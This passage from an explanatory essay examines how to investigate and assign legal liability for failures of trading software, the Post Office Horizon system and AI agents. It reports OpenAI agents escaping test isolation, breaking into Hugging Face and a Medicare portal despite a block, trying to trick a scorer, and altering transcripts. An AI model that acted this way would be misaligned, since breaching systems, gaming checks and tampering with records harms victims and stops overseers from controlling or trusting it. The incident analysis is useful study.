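| Old code stayed on the servers | A rule to delete retired code | A check for code that nothing uses |
| Nobody retested it in 2005 | A written duty to retest after changes | Tests that run automatically before release |
| One server lacked the new code | A second technician | A comparison of the code on all eight servers |
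| Nobody acted on 97 emails | A named person to read them | An alarm that keeps the router offline |
| Orders continued without end | Authority to disconnect at once | A halt when orders sent far exceed orders received |
| The position grew into billions | A trader watching the limits | An automatic block at a firm-wide limit |
| Removing the new code spread the fault | A rule to disconnect before experimenting | A trial on a server with no market connection |

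In its order, the SEC mentions the second technician, the retest, the emails, the comparison of orders and the firm-wide limit. It concludes that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the whole event. The other entries are ordinary engineering practice.

People had plenty of time to act before the market opened at 9:30, including the 89 minutes after the emails began. After that, only software could have acted quickly enough. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop trading. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold short. At an even pace over 45 minutes, that $6.65 billion total would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

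The loss wouldn't have happened if the technician hadn't missed a server, and it also depended on several decisions that managers had made, or failed to make, over nine years. The technician would have been a convenient culprit, but the SEC brought its case against the firm for inadequate controls. Power Peg ran as coded, so its only faults were ones that people had put there or left there.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used weekend test data to quote live prices on the Monday, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised Knight for making only changes that would prevent the exact same problem from recurring.

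### The Horizon prosecutions

Unlike Knight, the British Post Office spent years denying that its software had failed. Its branches began using Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It also prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon. The Post Office brought most of these cases itself, which made it the investigator and prosecutor as well as the supposed victim.

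English law made this easier by presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission considered this requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Courts then returned to the older common-law presumption about machines. A sub-postmaster who wanted to challenge Horizon first needed some evidence of a fault, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

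A system can be reliable in general and still be the more likely explanation for a particular shortfall. In a hypothetical network of 10,000 branches that balance their accounts weekly, software that creates a false shortfall once in 10,000 accounts would produce one a week, or 52 a year. If 50 sub-postmasters a year also stole, the software would cause slightly more than half of the shortfalls. A court therefore needs to know more than how rarely a system fails.

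In *Bates v Post Office*, a civil case brought by 555 claimants, Mr Justice Fraser found in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could use privileged access to insert or change a branch's transactions remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. An entry under a sub-postmaster's login therefore didn't prove that she had made it.

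The Post Office also withheld records. In the civil case, it resisted disclosing Fujitsu's log of known errors. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in its prosecutions had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. Lawyers for the convicted sub-postmasters, including Seema Misra's, didn't see this advice until 2020. Misra had gone to prison in 2010, while pregnant, over a shortfall of about £74,000 at her branch in Surrey. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in May 2024.

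The presumption stayed in force after the convictions were overturned. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether and how to change it. Anyone preparing a case in England or Wales should check whether legislation has followed. Simply restoring the 1984 rule would burden prosecutors, who would have to prove that the machine worked every time they used a breath test or a text message. A better rule might keep the presumption for simple devices and require anyone relying on a complex system to disclose its known errors, its recent changes and who could alter its records.

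The retailer can adopt the same rule for its own disciplinary cases. If it accuses the employee who typed the clean-up request, she should be able to see the agent's error reports and version history, and find out who else could have changed the agent's log. There is less reason to presume that an AI agent worked correctly than that an accounting program did, because the agent can produce different results from the same input on different days.

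### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software inside closed environments. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to a research model that the company never meant to release, and acknowledges that no human had directed it.

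One of OpenAI's internal teams saw warning signs in late May, when agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages and reached the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. Staff opened a security investigation the next day, fixed some weaknesses and rebuilt the service. The rebuild erased the agents' messages, which were part of the evidence. The people leading the response didn't know how significant those messages were. OpenAI then resumed its tests before reconstructing what had happened, and by 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate.

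The main intrusion into Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July after an alert about unusual activity on its own network, and connected that activity to the intrusion the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, cites a talk OpenAI gave in August, which said that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke certain credentials and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

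OpenAI's account contains evidence that both the agents and the company were at fault. The agents went well beyond their tasks. Some described the attack in their reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, although others refused to take part. But OpenAI hadn't applied the safeguards it uses for its public products to these tests, and it wasn't running the programs that monitor its models' reasoning on them. It had also set tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

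OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise the company's infrastructure in the same kind of test. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the standing instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT. By the test of the competent substitute, much of the fault therefore lay in how OpenAI had set up the tests. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is less convincing, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident specifically to recognise this sort of behaviour.

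OpenAI investigated with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents' main aim was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. In their reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, but it didn't, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

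Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. OpenAI chose the period for them to review, 26 June to 13 July, and excluded the earlier incidents in training, its own investigation and its planned repairs. METR's report therefore gives no independent account of why OpenAI failed to act on the signs in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings, but takes them from OpenAI's own technical report.

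METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where the text notes it. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Knight had much less control over its outside reviewer. The SEC required Knight to hire a consultant whom SEC staff could reject, to give that consultant access to its files and employees, and to let the consultant send the report to the SEC and Knight at the same time.

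Another difficulty was that METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI programs, which it calls "often-unreliable", to analyse them. The agents had also altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated. The changes it found were small, but they are a good reason to keep a log where the agent can't reach it.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Unlike Hugging Face, the Australian government did not notice its intruder. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information. The agent got in anyway and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled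 in parliament to date what followed.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Agency confirms the weakness, tells the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline | 88 |
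| 19 September | Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed old records after the attack on Hugging Face. It then took at least 29 days to tell the agency, which it did by writing to an inbox for security tips from the public. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen the matter as technical and looked for technical contacts. Kwon accepted that giving notice with partial information would have been better. OpenAI has since changed its practice, and he said it reported a later incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

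The agency was slow too. It graded the incident "low" in impact, which was reasonable for the data involved but gave officials little reason to hurry. The grade did not reflect that a company's software had broken into a government system without anyone telling it to. The agency also had its own reasons for keeping the breach quiet, and its security chief wanted OpenAI to agree not to publicise it without the government's consent.

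Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, examined the breach. A separate rapid review looked at the government's arrangements for such incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists Services Australia among the bodies that carried out the rapid review, so the agency helped to review a response in which it had taken part. On 10 November the government published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but did not publish the review's findings. The federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime (press reports compiled in HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*).

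One recommendation is that the government should "consider" compulsory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty to report and sets no starting date. Without such a duty, outsiders depend heavily on the company that runs the agent to disclose incidents. Kwon agreed with the committee that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents and is spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for more. Victims could not do that search themselves because only OpenAI has the records.

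Outsiders sometimes find an incident first. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how independent researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German website for software developers. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI had known about the episode but hadn't disclosed it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which the company said there was no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI has promised to write one, but a company that writes its own standard also decides what counts as reportable.

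### Why a model's reasons are not testimony

When the manager interviews the administrator, she describes what she remembers. She risks her job if she lies, and he can ask about details that only somebody who was there would know. But people also misremember and invent respectable reasons for what they did, so a careful investigator doesn't rely on an interview alone.

A model questioned the day after a failure has no information about the run unless the investigator supplies the record. If she does, the model is in the same position as anyone else who reads the log, so its answer may be a useful summary but isn't witness testimony.

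Reasoning that the model wrote during the run is better evidence, because it existed before the deletion and may have influenced it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested how complete such reasoning is. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. When the hint was presented as information from unauthorised access, Claude mentioned it 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent.

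What a model leaves out therefore proves little. Suppose the retailer's investigator thinks there is an even chance that the misleading label caused the deletion, and the agent's reasoning doesn't mention the label. If the model mentions real influences 25 per cent of the time and never mentions imaginary ones, the probability that the label was to blame falls only from 50 per cent to

(0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) = 43 per cent.

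Newer models may do better, and an agent on a long task probably has to write down more of its plan than a model answering a multiple-choice question. The reasoning of OpenAI's agents was revealing. If an administrator had written that her actions were arguably unauthorised and then continued, a prosecutor would use the note to prove what she knew. When an agent writes the same words, they show that the prohibition was in its text and did not stop it. That can help engineers find the cause, but nobody can use it to prove guilt.

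How much an investigator can check also depends on her access to the agent's reasoning. For commercial reasons, OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty extracts verbatim, so METR paraphrased others, and readers of the report can't check those paraphrases. An investigator with full access can also test a stated reason. If the agent wrote that it deleted the table because of the label, she can remove the label and run the agent again.

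### Correcting the cause

After investigating an administrator, an employer can restrict her access, train her or dismiss her. These measures have rough equivalents for software, each with its own risks.

| Finding | Remedy for the administrator | Remedy for the software | Risk with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much access | Remove permissions | Revoke or narrow the credential | It may find another credential |
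| A recent change caused the mistake | Return to the old procedure | Roll back to an earlier version | The old version may not suit the current system |
| Poor judgement | Training and supervision | Retrain the model or rewrite its instructions | New faults may appear elsewhere |
| The same danger exists at other organisations | Warn a professional body, if she belongs to one | Recall or update every copy | Some copies may be out of the provider's reach |
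| Unfit for the work | Dismissal | Withdraw it, or delete it if a regulator orders this | Deletion can destroy evidence |

Dismissing the administrator affects one person. Her colleagues may never make her mistake, and she may make it again at her next employer. But if the agent confuses two table names because of how the provider trained it, all ten of the retailer's copies have the same fault, as do the copies at every other company using that version. The retailer should therefore report the failure to the provider even if it has solved the problem for itself, and the provider should warn its other customers.

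The repair can spread just as widely. In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her as it tried to pull over. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars and changed how they respond after a collision. An employer could not correct 950 human drivers at once by retraining one of them. A bad repair spreads in the same way, as Knight found when it removed the new code from seven servers.

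Some faults, however, come from how one customer set up its copy. If the retailer's agent caused damage because an engineer had connected it to the live database, the retailer has to remove the connection itself, since an update from the provider won't. Other customers may need no correction.

OpenAI changed both its models and its organisation. It quarantined the research model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that nobody would keep using it. It delayed some training and began teaching its models to stop when a task is impossible. It also clarified who can halt a run and who can approve a restart. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A similar rule could have helped Knight's technicians, but at Knight's average rate of loss, 30 minutes would still have cost about $307 million. Trading software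 therefore needs an automatic pause, and OpenAI says that it eventually wants automatic shutdown for severe problems too.

People who repair a system should test the repair on more than the original accident. Knight's changes in 2011 dealt only with the system that had failed, and OpenAI's repairs in early July 2026 closed particular routes, but the agents soon found others. The retailer could test its corrected agent with different misleading labels, different databases and differently worded requests. The table in the section on audits shows how many tests the retailer would need.

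Regulators sometimes order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos, because it had misled those users about how it used facial recognition. Deletion took away the benefit of data the company shouldn't have used. Deleting a model that has caused an accident would also ensure that nobody runs it again, but that would prevent investigators from rerunning it. A regulator should therefore have an independent body keep a sealed copy until all related cases and appeals are over. Seema Misra's appeal, which succeeded more than ten years after her conviction, depended on records that the Post Office and Fujitsu still had.

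## Who pays and who is punished

Correcting the agent doesn't pay anybody back, so somebody still has to bear the $420,000 loss. If the administrator deleted the table, the outsiders would normally sue her employer, the retailer, under vicarious liability. They must prove that the retailer employed her, that she committed a legal wrong such as negligence, and that she did so while doing her job. They don't have to prove that her managers did anything wrong. In England and the United States, the retailer can't escape liability by showing that it chose and supervised her carefully, but German law gives employers roughly that defence.

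The administrator may also be personally liable. The outsiders could sue her, the retailer or both, but they couldn't collect the same damages twice.

People who sue for negligence might not recover all their losses. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, where nobody was injured and no property was damaged, unless the defendant had taken on some special responsibility. This applies whether a human administrator or software caused the loss. A supplier who lost a week's orders might do better to sue on its contract.

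### Treating software like an employee

A court could extend vicarious liability to make the retailer pay for its agent's mistakes as it does for its staff's. But the rule makes an employer liable for a wrong committed by an employee, and a program can't commit a wrong because it has no legal duties to breach. The outsiders could prove that the retailer ran the agent and that the agent deleted the table during a task for the retailer, but they couldn't identify a negligent employee.

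Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's survey of the field, notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense. The firm concludes that a company can't blame its software for acting on its own, and that whoever uses a tool is responsible for what it does. The second conclusion is too broad. A driver whose brakes fail without warning after a proper service generally doesn't have to pay for the crash. Even if a company can't blame its software, outsiders harmed by it still have to prove that somebody was careless or broke a promise.

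The best-known attempt by a company to blame its software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada refused the refund because its actual policy didn't allow late applications. It suggested to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was more accurate than another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages.

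In *Moffatt*, the tribunal found Air Canada itself negligent because it had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal did not hold the airline liable as the chatbot's employer. The ruling is a small-claims decision and doesn't bind other courts.

A legislature could still adopt the comparison with employees by making the retailer pay if a careful administrator would have avoided the mistake. The outsiders would then be in the same position in both versions of the accident. The comparison works for clean-up jobs, but not for work that no human does. For example, Knight Capital's router sent 4 million orders in 45 minutes, and nobody can say how carefully a person would have done that.

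It is also unclear whether the agent would be an employee of the retailer, which gives it tasks, or of the provider, which trained it and can change it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that Workday, which sells hiring software, could be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. The "agent" in that argument was the company, which can pay damages, rather than its software.

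### Negligence

Without a rule of this kind, the outsiders' most general claim is negligence, which they can bring against the retailer, the provider or both. They must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would, and so caused a loss that the law compensates.

An AI agent makes carelessness harder to prove because the careless act, if there was one, may have happened months before the accident. Perhaps an engineer connected the live database without asking why a clean-up tool needed it, or the provider released a model that it knew confused similar names. The outsiders weren't there and don't have the records. The retailer can also blame the provider's model, and the provider can blame the retailer's permissions. Courts sometimes infer carelessness if the accident rarely happens without it and the defendant controlled the cause. An unwanted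 deletion of a live customer table might qualify, but the inference is easier against the retailer, which controlled the database, than against the provider.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The retailer therefore couldn't defend itself against its customers' claims by saying that no person chose the table. The statute still allows it to bring evidence that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, that something else caused the loss, or that the provider shared the blame.

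Under AB 316, the customers would still have to prove that the retailer was careless. If the retailer had tested the agent well, restricted its permissions and kept backups, it could cite those precautions in its defense and might well win. The statute mainly stops companies from arguing that the agent acted autonomously instead of offering such evidence. After *Moffatt*, most courts would probably have rejected that argument anyway.

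### Defective products

Under strict product liability, a claimant doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. She must prove that the product was defective, that the defect harmed her, and that the law covers that kind of harm. American courts long hesitated to call software a product. Dickinson Wright cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) as a sign that this is changing. In that case, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward, without yet deciding whether the chatbot was defective.

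Defects are hard to identify in software that behaves differently from run to run. One wrong deletion in 10,000 requests doesn't prove that an agent is badly designed, just as one crash doesn't prove that a car is. In many American states, the claimant has to show that a safer design was feasible, which might be an agent that delays every permanent deletion. She will probably need an expert witness and access to the provider's tests.

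Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wants Congress to classify AI systems as products. His office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* describes the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would do so. In the text on Congress.wiki, one ground for a claim against a developer is failure to take reasonable care over the design. The classification would change less for claims on that ground than it appears to, since negligence law already requires proof of carelessness.

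The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Software counts as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, unless it is free and open-source and supplied outside a commercial activity. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning after the sale. According to a recital, a passage explaining the directive's purpose, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable. A manufacturer also can't avoid liability by arguing that a defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from a software update under its control.

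The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect in any of these circumstances:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that sort of harm.
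- The product obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. An agent's provider would therefore have good reason to keep the sort of records described earlier.

None of this would help the retailer much, because only natural persons, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not data that people use for professional purposes. The customer table is business data, so the retailer's $300,000 and the suppliers' losses wouldn't qualify, and the customers' financial losses probably wouldn't either. If a family bought a similar agent and it destroyed their private photographs, they could claim the cost of recovering them. The European Commission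 also proposed a companion law to help people harmed by AI prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Contracts and "solely responsible" terms

A claim for breach of contract is often the simplest route for someone who has a contract. The claimant must prove that the other side broke a promise and that she suffered a loss as a result, but she usually doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If the retailer promised to deliver a sofa by Friday and didn't, it has broken its promise whether an administrator, an agent or a hardware fault destroyed the order, unless the contract excuses such events. Agents can also create obligations. Dickinson Wright points out that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, an "electronic agent" can bind a company to a contract that no human reviewed.

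Autonomy matters more when the retailer sues the provider. Few providers promise that an agent will always choose correctly, so the retailer may struggle to show that the wrong deletion broke a promise. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI companies has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

Suppose a court finds the retailer 75 per cent to blame for the deletion and the provider 25 per cent, and local law allows damages for this kind of financial loss. The outcome between the two companies then depends on their contract.

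| Terms between the companies | Retailer bears | Provider bears |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about mistakes | $315,000 | $105,000 |
| Retailer can't claim its own losses from the provider | $390,000 | $30,000 |
| Retailer must also repay the provider for outsiders' claims | $420,000 | $0 |

The outsiders get their $120,000 in every case, because they never agreed to the provider's terms. An indemnity, or promise to repay, only decides which company finally pays, though it can affect the outsiders indirectly. If the retailer goes bankrupt, they can pursue the provider, whose indemnity is then worth very little. The words "solely responsible" don't clearly create an indemnity, so the two companies might well go to court over their meaning.

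The customers did accept the retailer's own terms when they bought something, and those terms may limit what it owes them, but courts don't enforce every such limit. English law requires many standard terms between businesses to be reasonable, gives consumers more protection, and doesn't let any business exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury. The EU directive also prevents manufacturers from contracting out of their liability to injured people.

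The retailer has the most bargaining power before it signs. It could ask the provider to accept liability up to a fixed sum, or at least for faults the provider knew about and didn't disclose. A small retailer probably won't get either. If it doesn't, it should decide how much access to give the agent on the assumption that it will bear the whole $420,000.

### Computer crime and intent

In criminal law, a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and serious offences usually require a guilty state of mind. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Victims who lose at least $5,000 can also sue under it, and they need only show that their claims are more likely true than not.

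A criminal who tells an agent to break into a hospital's computers intends the break-in, and the agent is his tool. Intent is harder to establish when an agent breaks in by itself while doing a legitimate task, as OpenAI's did at the Australian Medicare portal. The person who set the task didn't want a break-in, the company may not have known about it, and the program has no intention that the law recognises. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made this point at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He said that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit the use of hacking laws, and that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair practices might work better in some cases.

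The first American appeals court to consider how these laws apply to AI agents ruled on 4 August 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an agent that can shop for the user. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site, but only the browser, running on the user's computer, communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI out of the shop. Perplexity had chosen not to label the agent's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

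In March a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop, but temporary stays kept the order from taking effect, according to Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then set the order aside because Amazon was unlikely to win. It reasoned that the CFAA concerns access by a person and that the agent was "a tool, not a person", so the user had accessed Amazon with the tool's help. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* reports that the judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to prosecution.

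The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including tort claims. They also noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who runs the blog that published the article, comments that courts may now look closely at how much a provider does for its users and treat the provider as the legally relevant actor if it does too much, though nobody yet knows where that limit is.

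The reasoning seems less helpful to OpenAI. No customer sent OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and they were running in the company's own tests. If an agent is the tool of whoever uses it, the user here was presumably OpenAI. A non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under the same California computer crime statute that prosecutors used against Terry Childs. Dickinson Wright quotes its argument that companies can't avoid the consequences "just by claiming that 'an AI did it.'" That answers the excuse, but a claimant would still have to prove that OpenAI had the state of mind the statute requires. Childs deliberately withheld passwords, whereas OpenAI denies directing the attack.

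Computer crime law is irrelevant to the retailer's own accident, because the retailer had given the agent access to the live database.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, announced a bill on 1 October 2026 to deal with the intent problem. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate rules for operators and developers of agents. Parts of the CFAA would apply to an operator who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US and state attorneys general could sue to stop offenders.

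This replaces the question of whether anybody intended the break-in with the question of what people knew and did beforehand, which investigators can answer from test results, emails and permissions. A developer whose own tests showed that its agent could break into servers would find it hard to deny that it had reason to know. Almost every capable model can now find and exploit some weaknesses in software, so most cases against developers would probably depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable.

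The rule for operators is less clear, because "reckless" could describe either the operator or the agent. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and nobody has shown that an agent does this in the legal sense. The rule makes sense if the operator has to be reckless, which is how Hawley explained his plan before the announcement. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as saying that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". If the word applies to the agent, courts would have to decide what a reckless program is. Anyone relying on the bill should check the official text on this point.

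The bill is not law. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, said it had been "announced", while MeriTalk reported that the senators had introduced it. On 9 November Dickinson Wright was still describing what would happen if it passed. Its prospects look uncertain, because President Trump has repeatedly rejected new regulation of AI, and most Republicans at the September hearing were more worried about falling behind China. Democrats also have plans. In *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, Grande (2026) reports that a House Democrat released a draft on 7 October to make it easier to sue AI developers.

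Even if it passed, the bill wouldn't cover the clean-up agent's mistake, which involved no hacking.

### Who bears the retailer's losses

The retailer bears most or all of its own $300,000 loss under every route, because it chose the agent, gave it access and probably signed away its claims against the provider. Who bears the outsiders' $120,000 loss depends much more on the route.

| Route | The retailer's $300,000 | The outsiders' $120,000 |
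|---|---|---|
| Employer's liability, if the administrator did it | Retailer, since she couldn't repay it | Retailer, if she was careless |
| The same rule, extended to software | Retailer | Retailer, if a careful administrator would have avoided the mistake |
| Negligence | Retailer, less any share it can recover from a careless provider | Retailer, provider or both, if they were careless; otherwise the outsiders |
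| Product liability | Retailer | Mostly the outsiders, because the losses are financial |
| Contract | Retailer, unless the provider broke a promise and didn't exclude liability | Retailer, for promises it broke; otherwise the outsiders |
| Criminal law | Retailer | The outsiders, since nobody committed a crime |

The entries for negligence and employer's liability are correct only if the court awards damages for financial loss. If it doesn't, customers and suppliers without a useful contract bear their own losses in both versions of the accident.

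Where courts do award such damages, replacing the administrator with an agent leaves outsiders worse off in one situation. The retailer must pay for the administrator's careless mistake even if its managers did everything right, but if the agent makes the same mistake and everyone at both companies took reasonable care, the outsiders get nothing in negligence. A company could therefore reduce what it owes outsiders by replacing staff with software, which is a good argument for extending the employer's rule to agents or adopting a stricter one.

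### When a penalty changes what a company does

Compensation and fines can prevent accidents as well as pay for them, but only if the cost falls on someone who can spend money on prevention, such as the retailer's directors.

Suppose a company runs software that has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. A control that costs $2 million a year would reduce the chance to 1 per cent. The expected harm it averts is

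(0.05 − 0.01) × $100 million = $4 million a year.

The control is worth twice what it costs. But the company compares the cost only with the harm it would bear itself. If it bears a share *s*, the control saves it *s* × $4 million, so it gains from buying the control only if

*s* × $4 million > $2 million, or *s* > 0.5.

A company that bears 40 per cent of the harm would spend $2 million on the control to save $1.6 million. If it cares only about money, it won't buy the control, and everyone else will face $100 million accidents five times as often as they would with it.

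Contracts can easily reduce a company's share to less than half. In the earlier example, a provider that excluded the retailer's claims bore $30,000 of $420,000, or about 7 per cent, and with an indemnity it bore nothing. The small share does little harm if the retailer can install the control itself. If only the provider can, for instance by retraining the model, the retailer would have to pay the provider to do it, but may not know the fault exists.

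A company also pays a smaller share of the harm it causes if victims can't find out who harmed them. If victims identify the company only 40 per cent of the time, it expects to pay for 40 per cent of the harm even if courts always award full damages. A court could correct this by multiplying the damages by 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, in the cases it hears. That doesn't work for companies without much money, because a company with $30 million can't lose more than $30 million. The control therefore saves it only 0.04 × $30 million, or $1.2 million a year, however large the award.

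American courts have used similar arithmetic since 1947, when Judge Learned Hand suggested that it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. By that test the company in the example is negligent, so it should have to pay for the whole harm, which would make the control worth buying. But the victims would have to prove what the control would have cost and achieved, and the company holds most of that information.

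The calculation also assumes that companies estimate their risks correctly. Knight Capital had not paid for a second technician to check an installation, even though it would bear its own losses if something went wrong. It lost more than $460 million, which made the SEC's $12 million penalty minor by comparison. Liability could hardly have given it a stronger reason to be careful. Companies that underestimate a danger need audits and compulsory controls as well as the threat of damages.

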